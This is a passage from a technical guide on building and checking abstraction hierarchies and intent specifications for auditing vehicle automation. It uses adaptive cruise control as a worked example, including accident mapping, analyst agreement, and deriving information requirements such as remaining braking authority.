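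Intent specifications also record assumptions, which an auditor may need more than the design. TCAS has to protect aircraft closing on each other at up to 1,200 knots, because its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots. Another requirement covers 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, because the designers thought traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Anyone auditing the system after 2010 therefore knows to check that assumption first. Leveson observes that when nobody records such assumptions, the numbers become "gospel" and people are afraid to change them.

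Some assumptions are about the operator. Pilots can switch TCAS to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions to climb or descend. The designers assumed that pilots would use this mode on final approach to parallel runways, where aircraft can come close enough to trigger an unwanted instruction. This assumption links to an audit procedure at level 6. Leveson explains that people tend to change how they use automation over time, sometimes dangerously, so someone has to check whether the assumption still holds.

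In *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson applied the method to MAPS, the software that moves a robot around a hangar to service the heat-resistant tiles of the Space Shuttle. After startup or any temporary shutdown, MAPS leaves control with a human operator. The specification records the reason, which is that only a person can judge whether the floor is clear of obstacles. An auditor could learn the rule from the code, but not the reason for it. The specification also requires MAPS to log events and errors so that engineers can fine-tune the software. An investigator who knows this purpose will not expect the log to contain everything an accident inquiry needs.

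These examples show that engineers can write such links, but not that a project team will keep them up to date. Leveson wrote the top levels for TCAS to test whether the approach was feasible, and the robot example covers only levels 1 to 3 of a design that its authors had altered to make it more interesting to study. *Semantic Decoupling* reports wider use in aerospace projects, but it was written by people who developed the method.

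Timing is the main practical difficulty. Navarro and her co-authors doubt that anyone could reconstruct the reasons for design decisions afterwards in a large project with high staff turnover. Someone who starts documenting a cruise control after its release can still list its equipment and functions, but may never find out why the designers chose 1.8 seconds.

### Choosing between them

The most useful set of levels depends on what an auditor will need to ask.

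| Audit question | Five levels | Purpose, process, performance | Intent specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this component serve, and what depends on it? | Yes | Only in outline | Yes |
| Was someone using the controller as its designers intended? | Partly, from the stated purposes | Yes, if the purpose entry gives conditions of use | Yes, including the designers' assumptions |
| How often has it failed? | Only if values accompany the items | Yes | Partly, from error reports |
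| Why did the designers choose this limit? | Rarely | No | Yes, if they recorded the reason |
| Which code implements this requirement? | Only if the analyst adds references | No | Yes |

A team that is still designing a controller should consider an intent specification, because the team can record the reasons for its decisions while people remember them. For an existing controller, five levels are more realistic. The analyst can attach performance values to the items and note beside each value who chose it and why, or that nobody knows.

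### Sources and questions

An abstraction hierarchy represents knowledge that the analyst has to get from other sources. Design documents are the best source for purposes, limits and the division of functions among components. Manuals give the conditions of use and what the manufacturer told the driver, though they rarely explain which functions serve which purposes. Code contains the control rule that actually runs. Interviews can supply reasons and connections that nobody wrote down.

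These sources will sometimes disagree. Suppose the manual gives a gap of 1.8 seconds but the code contains 1.6. The analyst should enter 1.6, because the hierarchy has to describe how the car actually behaves. They should also record the discrepancy beside it, since it may be the analyst's most important finding.

Naikar and colleagues wrote a set of questions and keywords for each level. Oh and Ham had three experienced analysts review the questions, merge the overlapping ones and add others that suit engineering systems. The resulting list has 41 questions. The table below paraphrases a few of them and adds places to look for the answers.

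| Level | Questions | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What did the designers want the system to achieve? What laws and other constraints apply to it? | Requirements, regulations, sales material |
| Abstract function | How can anyone judge whether it is achieving its purposes? Which conservation laws must hold? | Safety analyses, standards, control engineers |
| Generalized function | What has to happen, whatever the equipment? What do similar systems do? | Architecture documents, manuals for rival products |
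| Physical function | What can each component do, and what are its limits? | Code, data sheets, test reports |
| Physical form | What objects are there, and how are they arranged? | Parts lists, drawings, the car itself |

The keywords help with long documents. Words such as "benchmark", "priority" or "limit" often mark material for the abstract function level, so the analyst can stop at them and ask the questions for that level. Oh and Ham also suggest building interviews around the keywords when an expert has little time.

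They expect the list of questions to reduce omissions and make different analysts' results more alike. They tried it only on a reactor cooling system, and they say experiments are still needed to compare analyses done with and without it.

### Working from both ends

Oh and Ham recommend an order of work that Ham had proposed earlier.

1. Write down the functional purposes.
2. Draft the generalized functions those purposes require.
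3. List the physical objects.
4. Describe what each object does.
5. Revise the generalized functions in the light of what the objects do.
6. Fill in the abstract functions.

This order leaves the hardest level until last, when the analyst knows most about the system. It also makes the analyst check the middle of the hierarchy from both directions. For cruise control, working down from "keep a safe gap" leads to a function that identifies the vehicle ahead. Working up from the radar leads only to a function that measures the distance to anything that reflects its signal, including a sign gantry. Some component has to decide which of those objects is a vehicle in the same lane. An analyst who worked only from the top might assign that decision to the radar and leave out the tracking software that makes it.

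If the higher functions are hard to find, the analyst can use an existing checklist. Ham (2015), in *Modelling work domain knowledge with the combined use of abstraction hierarchy*, takes one from living systems theory, which lists functions common to living systems. He warns that the approach may suit only engineering systems.

The analyst should record every link at both ends, so that a mismatch reveals a mistake. Oh and Ham do this for their reactor cooling system. Their entry for "physical barrier", the function that keeps radioactive material in, names the closed coolant circuit as one of its means, but their entry for the circuit lists three functions and omits the barrier. Someone who started from the circuit's entry, perhaps because a pipe had cracked, would miss the circuit's role in containing radioactive material.

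A workable rule for the analyst is to stop dividing an item into parts when a fault in any of the parts would lead to the same finding and the same repair. The radar and the tracking software need separate entries because the radar's supplier handles faults in the radar and the programmers handle faults in the software. The chips inside the radar can share an entry because a garage would replace the whole unit. If investigators later find that one chip fails in cold weather, they can divide the entry.

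### The hierarchy for adaptive cruise control

The following table applies this procedure to a simple adaptive cruise control. All figures are illustrative. Each entry lists the item above it under "Serves" and the items below it under "Served by", so each link appears at both ends.

| Level | Item | Serves | Served by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | FP1. Hold the speed the driver chose | | AF1 |
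| | FP2. Keep a safe gap behind the vehicle ahead | | AF2 |
| Abstract function | AF1. Speed changes only through acceleration, and should settle at 110 km/h | FP1 | GF2, GF3 |
| | AF2. The distance changes at the difference between the two speeds, and the gap should be at least 1.8 seconds | FP2 | GF1, GF2, GF3 |
| Generalized function | GF1. Identify the vehicle ahead and estimate its distance and speed | AF2 | PF1, PF2 |
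| | GF2. Regulate the car's acceleration | AF1, AF2 | PF3 |
| | GF3. Give priority to the speed or the gap | AF1, AF2 | PF3 |
| Physical function | PF1. The radar measures the distance and speed of reflecting objects | GF1 | F1 |
| | PF2. Tracking software selects one object as the vehicle ahead | GF1 | F2 |
| | PF3. Control software selects the mode and requests engine power or braking, up to 3.5 m/s² of braking | GF2, GF3 | F2 |
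| Physical form | F1. Radar unit behind the front badge | PF1 | |
| | F2. Control unit under the dashboard, with its software version | PF2, PF3 | |

Some links lead out of the table into the hierarchy of the car in traffic. The request in PF3 goes to the engine and brakes, and the car's own speed comes from the anti-lock brake computer, which that hierarchy lists as equipment. The two functional purposes also link upward to the larger purpose of travelling safely.

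Suppose the car has braked for a gantry 30 metres ahead. The auditor starts at PF3, where the software requested the braking, and goes up through GF2 to AF2. Thirty metres is too short a gap at 110 km/h, so braking was the correct response to the controller's estimate. The auditor then goes down from AF2 to GF1, which produced that estimate. According to the table, either the radar measured the distance wrongly (PF1) or the tracking software chose the wrong object (PF2). The gantry was 30 metres away, so the fault is in PF2. The auditor needs logged values for each step, but can tell from the hierarchy which values to look for.

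Auditing a missed motorcycle leads to a different part of the hierarchy. If the radar never detected the motorcycle, the fault entered at PF1. The controller then gave priority to the speed at GF3, and every function above the radar worked as designed.

### Three common errors

An instruction from the manual such as "press the button to set the speed" is a task, so it belongs in a decision ladder or a task analysis, not among the generalized functions. *A theoretical note on the relationship between work domain analysis and task analysis* (2007) distinguishes work domain analysis, which describes the object of control, from task analysis, which describes control itself.

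Capabilities are harder to distinguish from tasks when the system is a controller, because everything a controller does is control. "Regulate the car's acceleration" can stay in the hierarchy, since the system has that capability whatever happens on the road. "Brake when the vehicle ahead brakes" should be left out because it describes one response to one event, and it doesn't cover a car cutting in from the next lane. An entry that contains the word "when" or mentions something a person does is probably a task.

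Another mistake is to draw a part-whole link as a means-ends link. An analyst with a parts list might place the antenna, housing and mounting bracket under PF1 because they are all parts of the radar. Asking "why is this here?" of each part shows which links belong. The antenna sends and receives the signal, so it serves PF1. The bracket keeps the radar aimed correctly, and if it bends, the car may follow a vehicle in the next lane, so it also serves PF1. The manufacturer's logo on the housing serves no function and should have no link.

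Finally, a team may list a purpose that no component serves. It might add "keep the driver ready to take over", for example, because the safety department insists on it. The radar monitors the road and nothing in the table observes the driver, so the row's "Served by" cell is empty. The team should leave it empty until it knows why no component serves the purpose, rather than fill it with a vague link to the control unit.

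If no component in the hierarchy serves a stated purpose, the analyst may have missed one, such as a sensor in the steering wheel. The purpose may instead belong to the driver, in which case it should move to the hierarchy of the car in traffic. Or the manufacturer may have promised something the car can't do. Level 1 of an intent specification lists such limitations alongside the system's goals. The TCAS specification, for instance, records that the system gives no protection against aircraft without working transponders.

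### Lind's objection

Analysts who avoid those errors can still disagree about where an item belongs. Lind, who had set out the five levels with Rasmussen, came to think that neither the levels nor the links were clear enough. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (Lind, 2003) illustrates the problems with examples from power plants.

Oh and Ham's analysis of the reactor cooling system, published fifteen years later, shows how easily such ambiguity arises. It lists "transferring thermal energy to a steam generator" as one of two functional purposes and "transferring thermal energy" two levels down as a generalized function. Both purposes, heat transfer and reactor safety, link to all four abstract functions. Those links may well be correct, but an auditor can't use them to tell which functions matter for safety and which only for producing power.

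The cruise control table has similar problems. It lists "Keep a safe gap" as a functional purpose, but in a hierarchy of the car in traffic this would be a general function that serves safe travel. The table also uses "serves" for two different relations. The radar supplies GF1 with information, and GF2 holds the gap in AF2 within limits.

Lind argues in *Means and ends of control* that embedded controls are a deep problem for means-ends analysis in general, so modifying the abstraction hierarchy will not remove it. In cruise control, for example, the radar measures the gap so that the controller can regulate acceleration, the acceleration changes the gap, and the gap determines what the radar measures next. These steps form a loop, but a hierarchy has a top and a bottom, so the analyst has to cut the loop somewhere. The table leaves out the effect of the gap on the radar, and therefore doesn't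 show that a delay in the radar can make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly.

Lind's alternative, multilevel flow modelling, gives the analyst a fixed vocabulary for describing a process as flows of mass and energy. The flows are built from a few standard functions, such as sources, transports, stores, barriers and sinks. Separate relations show which functions achieve which goals. Control functions have their own symbols, and the vocabulary distinguishes maintaining a state from producing or preventing it.

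In such a model of the car, fuel is a source of energy, the engine transports the energy to the moving car, which stores it, and air resistance and the brakes are sinks. The cruise control is a function that maintains the stored energy by acting on the engine and the brakes. This makes clear what the controller acts on and what it is supposed to maintain, which "regulate the car's acceleration" leaves vague. The distance between two vehicles is harder to fit into the model because it is not a flow of mass or energy, and traffic law doesn't fit at all. The approach therefore works best in a process plant, where most of what matters is a flow.

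Defenders of the abstraction hierarchy can answer that it is useful even if its definitions are loose. *Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994), published nine years before Lind's critique, works through detailed examples and claims that the hierarchy supports reasoning about unanticipated faults, allows methods of reasoning that don't depend on the particular system, and suits the way people think. An operator could get these benefits even if analysts disagreed about whether an item belonged one level higher.

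Other replies are more practical. Hugo answered that analysts must adapt the method to each domain, although this also makes hierarchies harder to compare. Oh and Ham's questions are meant to make analysts more consistent. This would help, but two analysts who follow the questions can still make the same mistake.

Ambiguous links harm an audit more than ambiguous levels do. An auditor can still find an item placed one level too high, but may look for the wrong kind of fault if a link doesn't show what kind of support it represents. An easy remedy is to label each link with one of the kinds of support that Rasmussen and Lind distinguished in 1981. With the label "supplies distance and speed" on the link from PF1 to GF1, an auditor knows to compare the radar's figures with the real distance to the gantry. With the label "holds the gap within limits" on the link from GF2 to AF2, the auditor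 knows to check whether the braking restored the gap, and how quickly.

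## Checking the finished hierarchy

The cruise control hierarchy has twelve items joined by fourteen links. An auditor can rely on it only if two people using it to investigate the same incident would trace the failure to the same item and could produce evidence for each link they followed. Zhang and Lintern distinguish construct validity (the model follows the rules for drawing such models) from content validity (the model describes the real system accurately). An analyst can check construct validity at a desk in an hour, but checking content validity requires real incidents, a second analyst, the code and the car.

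### Structural checks

Under Zhang and Lintern's rules, every item below the top level must support something on the level directly above, and every item above the bottom level must have support from the level directly below. An analyst can test the cruise control table in three passes.

1. Start at each component and follow the "Serves" column up to a functional purpose, without skipping a level.
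2. Start at each purpose and follow the "Served by" column down to at least one component.
3. Look for any item that neither pass reached.

The table passes this check. Reading a few chains aloud also helps. Zhang and Lintern do this with a map: it shows route information, which supports route planning, which makes travel more efficient, which contributes to personal mobility. If any "which" sounds forced, that link is probably wrong.

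The table can pass these checks even if the analyst has left out an item or a link. If the analyst had forgotten the tracking software (PF2), the radar would still serve GF1, the control unit would still serve PF3, and the table would still pass. An auditor investigating the gantry would then find only the radar, which had measured the distance correctly. The analyst could also leave out any one of the four links from GF2 and GF3 to the abstract functions without failing a check, because the items at both ends have other links.

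A failed check can also reveal a gap in the system itself, as it does for the purpose of keeping the driver ready to take over. In Zhang and Lintern's model of a partly automated car, no function supports productivity, the chance to do other work during the trip.

### Scenario mapping

Scenario mapping tests whether the hierarchy's links lead to the cause of a real incident. The analyst matches each fact in the incident report with an item in the hierarchy, then follows the links from the failed purpose. The hierarchy is incomplete if a fact has no matching item, or if the cause has an item but no chain of links connects it to the failed purpose.

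An incident that Zhang and Lintern recount shows an omission in the cruise control table. Endsley, a researcher who studied her own driving in a Tesla, took over the steering and thought this had switched off the adaptive cruise control. It was still on, and she entered a curve uncomfortably fast and had to brake. Every part of the controller had worked. The table has an item that selects the mode (PF3), but none that tells the driver which mode is on. The analyst should add one and link it to "regulate speed" in the hierarchy of the car in traffic, because the driver needs to know whether the controller is regulating the speed.

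### Zhang and Lintern's driving models

Zhang and Lintern built three models of a single car in city traffic. The first covers manual driving. The second covers partial automation, where the automation steers and controls the speed while the driver monitors it. The third covers high automation, where the car does all the driving under specified conditions and nobody has to supervise it.

The analysts built the driving hierarchy mainly from engineering, sales and driver licensing documents, took the automated functions from owner's manuals, and filled the gaps from their own experience as drivers. The purpose at the top is mobility in a city. Below it are safety, productivity and efficiency, which a review of more than 40 surveys found to be the benefits people most often expect of automated vehicles. The third level contains driving functions that work on different time scales. Operational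 control keeps the car in its lane and at its speed from moment to moment, tactical control responds to hazards and opportunities, and strategic management plans the trip. The fourth level contains technical functions, such as detecting obstructions, and the fifth contains physical resources, which include the driver, the weather and the instruction manual.

They then mapped six accidents from reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

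| Vehicle | What happened | Where the mapping placed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two partly automated Teslas | Each hit a truck turning or crossing ahead, at the cruising speed the driver had set | Automation sensors; driver's attention |
| Two partly automated Teslas | Each sped up when the vehicle it was following changed lanes, although a collision was imminent | Automation sensors; driver's attention; possibly the lane-following logic |
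| Highly automated test car | Hit a pedestrian crossing the lane | Automation sensors |
| Highly automated shuttle | Stopped safely behind a truck, which then reversed into it | Operational control |

For the Teslas, the mapping pointed to problems with the sensors, the driver and the manual. The detection algorithm required the camera and the radar to agree. Zhang and Lintern suggest that letting either one trigger a response might detect critical objects faster and more reliably, though probably with more false alarms. Some drivers defeated the attention alarm by moving the steering wheel often enough while doing something else. Buyers may also never have learned the sensors' limits, so the model should include the manual.

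The accidents changed the model of the highly automated car the most. Zhang and Lintern first judged that the car seemed to support safety adequately, but after mapping the accidents involving a pedestrian and a reversing truck, they marked that support as questionable. They had already given the partly automated car the same mark, and they left it unchanged.

However, the exercise was a fairly weak test of the models. The investigators had already published their accounts, so the mapping showed that the models could represent known causes but did not test whether they would help anyone find unknown ones. The people who built the models also did the mapping. They caution against strong generalisations from so few accidents, and their account of the shuttle is inconsistent. They attribute the accident to operational control in their results but later to the automation's inability to respond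 tactically, a difference that would lead two auditors to send the problem to different engineers.

A team could run a stricter test by giving the hierarchy to an auditor who did not help build it, along with the facts of an incident but not the investigators' conclusions. The test should include some incidents in which the controller behaved correctly, such as one where it braked for a motorcycle the driver hadn't noticed, to see whether the auditor wrongly reports a fault.

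### Links that no document states

Zhang and Lintern acknowledge that their documents rarely discussed anything resembling a means-ends relation, so they inferred the links from their knowledge of how such systems work. They also had to infer some items on the two lowest levels, because a valid model needs unbroken chains. Their models therefore pass the structural checks partly because they filled the gaps themselves.

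This was reasonable, and most analysts will have to do the same. But an auditor who follows an inferred link relies on the analyst's opinion, and a manufacturer could fairly dispute any finding based on that link. The analyst should therefore record the evidence for each link. The entries below are illustrative.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The radar unit (F1) measures distance and speed (PF1) | Supplier's data sheet | Documented |
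| Tracking software (PF2) helps identify the vehicle ahead (GF1) | Code, and a track test with two vehicles | Tested |
| Giving priority to the speed or the gap (GF3) helps keep the gap at 1.8 seconds (AF2) | Analyst's reasoning | Inferred |

An auditor can use an inferred link to decide where to look, but should confirm it before blaming anyone.

### Agreement between analysts

Analysts can also disagree about what they infer. In *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004) compared independently developed models of two naval command and control environments. They knew of no earlier comparison of models of similar systems. The models had similar content and types of item, which the researchers took as evidence that the method can capture the fundamental purposes and constraints of such work.

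Some of the differences arose because one model covered more or went into more detail, and others because the method leaves some choices open. The conference version, *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, explains that the analysts differed over whether to represent the ship and its surroundings in one model or several, whether to include sensors explicitly, and how to describe the abstract functions. The choice about sensors would matter most to an auditor, who could not trace a false altimeter reading or a badly aimed radar to any item in a hierarchy that omits sensors.

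The comparison can't show how closely two analysts would agree about one system, because the models described two different ships. Differences between the models might come from differences between the ships.

The method's textbooks may contribute to disagreement between analysts. Naikar and colleagues discuss differences between the approach Rasmussen and his co-authors published in 1994 and the one Vicente published in 1999. Naikar doubts that Vicente meant to leave out all automation, and interprets his definition as allowing the model to include the relatively permanent structure of a control system but not its behaviour. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether cruise control belongs in the model.

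Cornelissen, McClure and colleagues (2014), in *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram*, tested reliability and validity more directly, but for a different product of cognitive work analysis, a diagram of the strategies people could use to do their work. They assessed how well novice analysts' results matched a reference and how consistent the results were when the analysts repeated the task. Individual performance was only average, but pooling the results into a group model improved both validity and reliability. The researchers recommend that analysts first work alone and then combine their models.

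The same procedure seems sensible for an abstraction hierarchy, although it may not bring the same improvement. It also can't correct a mistake that all the analysts copied from the same manual.

A team can measure agreement on its own hierarchy by dividing the number of links that appear in both analysts' versions by the number that appear in either:

agreement = links in both / links in either

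The following example compares two other analysts' versions with the cruise control table (illustrative figures).

| Second version | Links in both | Links in either | Agreement | Where an auditor would place the gantry fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the tracking software | 12 | 14 | 86% | The radar, wrongly, or nowhere |
| Splits the control software into engine and braking entries | 11 | 20 | 55% | The tracking software |

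The version with the higher score is much worse for an audit. A team should therefore also have two auditors review the same several incidents, each using a different version, and count how often they name the same fault. The team should then investigate the link behind each disagreement.

### Whether two different models can both be right

Some analysts would reply that disagreement is not a defect, because different models can suit different purposes. For example, Burns, Bryant and Chalmers (2005) modelled command and control on the Canadian Halifax class frigate in *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models*. *Object Worlds in Work Domain Analysis* models damage control on the same class of ship. It uses the idea of object worlds, meaning different people's views of a system, to help explain how its results compare with those of other naval models. An officer directing a battle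 and a sailor fighting a fire need different information about the same ship, so both models can be useful.

Naikar agrees that several models can help, but thinks analysts usually divide them in the wrong way. She contrasts two examples. For the design of a nuclear control panel, researchers drew one model for each group involved, such as structural engineers, who cared about strength, and human factors designers, who cared about comfort and ease of use. For a hospital, Rasmussen and his co-authors instead modelled areas of work such as cure, care and administration, then marked which people were concerned with each. Nurses are concerned with all three areas, and share the area of care with doctors and managers. If a head nurse's role changes, analysts can update the marks without changing the model of care.

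Naikar's preference for the hospital approach also suits an audit. If the manufacturer and the driver's insurer each drew their own model of cruise control, they could reach opposite findings about the gantry, each consistent with its own model. With a single model, the manufacturer may still look mainly at the tracking software and the insurer at the information in the driver's manual, but both have to explain the same braking event with the same links. The reply is therefore convincing for design but not for audit, where separate models are acceptable only if they lead to the same finding.

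### Checks against the code and the car

Two auditors can agree on a hierarchy that is wrong, so someone also has to compare it with the controller itself. A programmer can start with the commands to the engine and brakes and work backwards through the code, listing every input that affects them. If the controller uses an outside temperature sensor to limit braking on cold days, the hierarchy needs an entry for that sensor. The programmer should then work in the other direction and confirm that some code or hardware carries out each physical function in the hierarchy.

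The analyst can also use the links to predict what will happen when a component fails, and then check the prediction on a test track. In the cruise control table, the radar is linked only to the gap, so if a technician covers the radar, the car should stop keeping a gap but still be able to hold its speed. If the whole system switches off instead, the control software must be checking the radar before it allows either mode. This may be a sensible precaution, but it is missing from the table, so the analyst needs to add the check and link it to both the speed and the gap.

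Ordinary driving can reveal other omissions. If the car brakes when it is below its set speed and not following another vehicle, no function in the table explains the braking. A test driver who records such events will find connections that nobody thought to test.

These tests can confirm only that a connection exists. An auditor cannot tell from even a perfect match with the code whether the brakes responded quickly enough.

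### After each software change

Any software update can make a correct hierarchy wrong, and a team that looks only for new components can miss most of what changed. Zhang and Lintern's three models show this. To get from manual driving to partial automation, they added sensors, actuators and a processor. They also added a link from the instruction manual, because the driver now had to be told to keep watching the road. For high automation, the only new component was a navigation system, but the automation now had to detect everything outside the car, and the driver-monitoring function and most of the manual controls became redundant.

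Such changes are easy to lose track of. Zhang and Lintern say in describing their method that they deleted every link from the driver in the highly automated car, but their finished model keeps one, for choosing the destination. Listing the changes beside each version would help readers notice the discrepancy.

For example, a manufacturer might stop cruise control from braking for gantries by making the tracking software ignore stationary objects when the car is travelling at high speed. The analyst can check this update in five steps.

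1. Find the items the update alters. Here the only one is PF2.
2. Follow the links from it. They lead up through GF1 and AF2 to the safe gap, and down to the control unit with its new software version.
3. Repeat the structural checks. They all pass, because no item or link has changed.
4. Map the stored incidents again. The gantry no longer causes braking. But if the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary truck, the software now ignores the truck and the car speeds up towards it.
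5. Record the result and the software version, and update the evidence for any link that the change affects.

Only the fourth step finds the new danger, which closely resembles two of the Tesla accidents. A team should therefore keep every incident it has mapped and add new ones as they occur. (Systems whose behaviour changes through training need further checks, since nobody may have written down what changed.)

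The team should also keep the old hierarchy. Cars may receive an update on different days, and an investigation can begin years after an accident. The auditor needs the version that matches the software the car was running when the accident happened.

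## Deriving information requirements from the hierarchy

A hierarchy that has passed these checks connects the cruise control's braking to the gap it is meant to keep, but it doesn't yet give a driver or an auditor any values to look at. To provide those values, the analyst has to turn each item and link into an information requirement, which is a variable with its limit and source.

Designers of control rooms for refineries and chemical plants have often skipped this work. Bullemer, Reising and Jones (2009), in *Operator Interface Requirements*, report that the most common way to decide what a display contains is probably to copy the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams. Engineers draw those diagrams for building the plant, so the copied displays can split closely related equipment between screens and leave out limits and balances. Bullemer and colleagues saw one display that contained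 a single pump because the diagram was laid out that way.

### From an item to a requirement

The conversion has five steps.

1. Take an item from the hierarchy.
2. Name the variable that shows its state.
3. State the limit that makes the state acceptable.
4. Find the sensor or calculation that supplies the variable.
5. Mark the variable as available if a component already produces it, derivable if someone can calculate it from values that components produce, and missing otherwise.

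For the gap to the vehicle ahead (AF2), the variable is the gap in seconds, the minimum is 1.8 seconds, and the source is the radar's distance reading divided by the car's own speed. No sensor measures the gap in seconds, but it can be calculated from those two values, so it counts as derivable. The radar unit (F1) has to point straight ahead, so the variable is its aiming angle, and the limit might be one degree to either side (an illustrative figure). If nothing in the car measures that angle between garage visits, the requirement counts as missing.

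These labels describe which values exist, but a driver may be unable to see any of them. The control unit may calculate the gap many times a second without displaying it.

Naming the variable takes the most care, because a variable that is easy to measure may not be the one the operator needs. For "identify the vehicle ahead" (GF1), the variable has to indicate whether the tracked object is a vehicle in the same lane. The distance to the object is easy to read but does not indicate this.

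Bullemer and colleagues ask for both a low and a high limit on the flow of feed into a plant, since either extreme can disturb the process. A limit may also change with conditions. If the cruise control brakes less hard on cold days, the analyst should enter both braking limits and the temperature at which the limit changes.

Bullemer and colleagues look for missing information by comparing the instruments a plant has with the information its hierarchy calls for. They also ask operators and engineers which information is most critical, whether or not the console already displays it. The comparison is systematic, but the experts know about quirks that no diagram records, such as one pump running more often than its twin because it is more reliable. Together the two techniques expose "blind spots" in the instrumentation. The analyst then collects limits, equations and performance curves from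 the engineers. In the authors' experience, consoles most often lacked information from the top three levels of the hierarchy.

### From a link to a requirement

Two items can both be within their limits even though the link between them has failed. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of material an hour and sends out 92. Each flow may be normal, but the difference means eight tonnes an hour are leaking or piling up somewhere. Bullemer and colleagues therefore list the mass balance as a separate requirement.

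To turn a link in the hierarchy into an information requirement, the analyst names a variable at each end, writes down the relation that should hold between them, and sets a limit on how far and for how long they may depart from it. If either variable is missing, the link has no information requirement.

In the cruise control, the link from PF3 to GF2 connects the braking the software requests to the deceleration the car achieves. If the software requests 3 m/s² and the car slows at only 1.5 m/s², the road may be icy or the brakes worn. Detecting this requires both numbers. The comparison also has to allow for the brakes' response time, or normal braking would always look like a fault for the first half second.

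### Remaining braking authority

The link from GF2 to AF2, by which braking restores the gap, leads to the requirement that matters most to the driver. Suppose, using illustrative figures throughout this example, that the car is travelling at 110 km/h and comes up behind a lorry doing a steady 56 km/h. The closing speed is 54 km/h, or 15 m/s. To avoid a collision, the controller must reduce the closing speed to zero before the car reaches the lorry.

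Call the closing speed w and the distance d. If the car slows at a constant rate a, the closing speed reaches zero after w/a seconds. Its average over that time is w/2, so the car uses up a distance of w²/(2a). Setting this equal to d gives the deceleration the car needs:

a = w² / (2d)

At 60 metres this is about 1.9 m/s², and at 35 metres about 3.2 m/s².

The hierarchy lists a braking limit of 3.5 m/s². Suppose a software update has since lowered it to 3.0 for the sake of comfort. The controller's authority, meaning its power to deal with the situation by itself, then runs out at

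d = 15² / (2 × 3.0) = 37.5 metres

If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 7.5 metres before it starts to slow, so the controller has to act before the gap falls below 45 metres. Under the old limit, it could have waited until about 40 metres. A driver who had learned from experience what the car could handle would now be wrong by about five metres, without noticing any change.

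The driver therefore needs to know the remaining braking authority, which is the controller's braking limit minus the deceleration the situation requires. With a response delay of t seconds,

remaining authority = limit − w² / (2(d − wt))

The table compares this value with what an ordinary dashboard displays.

| Distance to the lorry | Set speed | Cruise control light | Gap | Deceleration required | Remaining authority |
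|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 110 km/h | On | 2.0 s | 2.1 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
| 45 m | 110 km/h | On | 1.5 s | 3.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 35 m | 110 km/h | On | 1.1 s | 4.1 m/s² | −1.1 m/s² |

The set speed and the light stay the same as the situation changes from one the controller can handle to one it cannot. The gap changes, but it is a poor guide to whether the controller can handle the situation. At 60 metres, the gap is still longer than the 1.8-second target, although the controller already needs about 70% of its braking. If the lorry were also doing 110 km/h, the car could follow it at 35 metres without needing to brake.

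An auditor can also use the calculation to find weaknesses in the control rule. A controller that brakes only when the gap falls below 1.8 seconds starts braking at 55 metres, which is early enough for this lorry. For a tractor doing 38 km/h, the closing speed is 20 m/s and the controller would have to start braking at about 77 metres. An auditor who finds that the rule depends only on the gap can report the problem before a driver encounters such a slow vehicle.

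The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. If the lorry starts to brake gently, at 1 m/s², when it is 60 metres away, the deceleration required rises from 2.1 to about 3.3 m/s², which is more than the controller can provide. The formula also leaves almost no gap between the car and the lorry's bumper. To keep five metres clear, the analyst should add five metres to each of the distances above.

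Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, based a display on time headway (the gap in seconds), time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed) and range rate (how fast the distance is changing). These are enough to calculate the required deceleration, which is the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. For the lorry at 60 metres, that is 15 m/s divided by 8 s, or about 1.9 m/s² before allowing for the delay.

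Seppelt and Lee used ecological interface design, which bases a display on the constraints that govern the controlled process. They explain that these constraints define what an operator needs in both normal and unexpected situations. For example, the braking limit applies whether the car ahead has slowed for a junction or lost a wheel.

### The requirements register

The analyst enters the results in a register, with one row for each requirement. The rows below come from every level of the cruise control hierarchy, and all their figures are illustrative.

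| Item or link | Variable | Limit | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP2. Keep a safe gap | Share of following time spent below 1.8 seconds | Under 5% | Calculated from successive gaps | Derivable |
| AF2. Gap and its rate of change | Gap in seconds | At least 1.8 | Radar distance divided by own speed | Derivable |
| GF2 to AF2. Braking restores the gap | Remaining braking authority | Above 0 m/s² | Radar distance and closing speed, brake delay, braking limit in the current software | Derivable |
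| GF1. Identify the vehicle ahead | Whether the tracked object is a vehicle in the same lane | Must be true | Tracking software reports its choice, but nothing checks it | Missing |
| GF3. Give priority to speed or gap | Current mode | Keeping a gap whenever a slower vehicle is in range | Control software | Available |
| PF3 to GF2. Requests change the acceleration | Requested minus actual deceleration | Within 0.5 m/s² after half a second | Control software and wheel speeds | Derivable |
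| PF1. Radar measures distance and speed | Quality of the returning signal | Above the supplier's minimum | Radar self-test | Available |
| F1. Radar unit | Angle of aim | Within 1° of straight ahead | None between garage visits | Missing |

The driver can help fill in the missing entry for GF1 by looking through the windscreen, provided that a display indicates which object the car is following. The analyst should add this display as a requirement, which is easy to meet because the tracking software already identifies the object. An auditor who was not in the car needs a record of what the driver could see, such as a camera image.

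The braking limit should appear with its software version. Otherwise someone may calculate the remaining braking authority using 3.5 m/s² for a car whose controller can brake at no more than 3.0 m/s², and conclude that the driver had no reason to intervene.

### The decision ladder

The register doesn't show who needs each value, or when. Bullemer and colleagues judge that a work domain analysis covers the information needs of routine monitoring comprehensively, but covers those of abnormal and emergency situations only moderately and doesn't cover the exchange of information between people at all. They did not measure this coverage. A decision ladder can supply some of what is missing.

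*A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) describes the decision ladder as a diagram shaped like a stepladder, with boxes for activities and ovals for the states of knowledge that result from them. The left leg covers noticing an alert, observing what is happening and identifying the state of the system. The top covers predicting the consequences, weighing the options and choosing a goal. The right leg covers choosing a task, planning a procedure and carrying it out.

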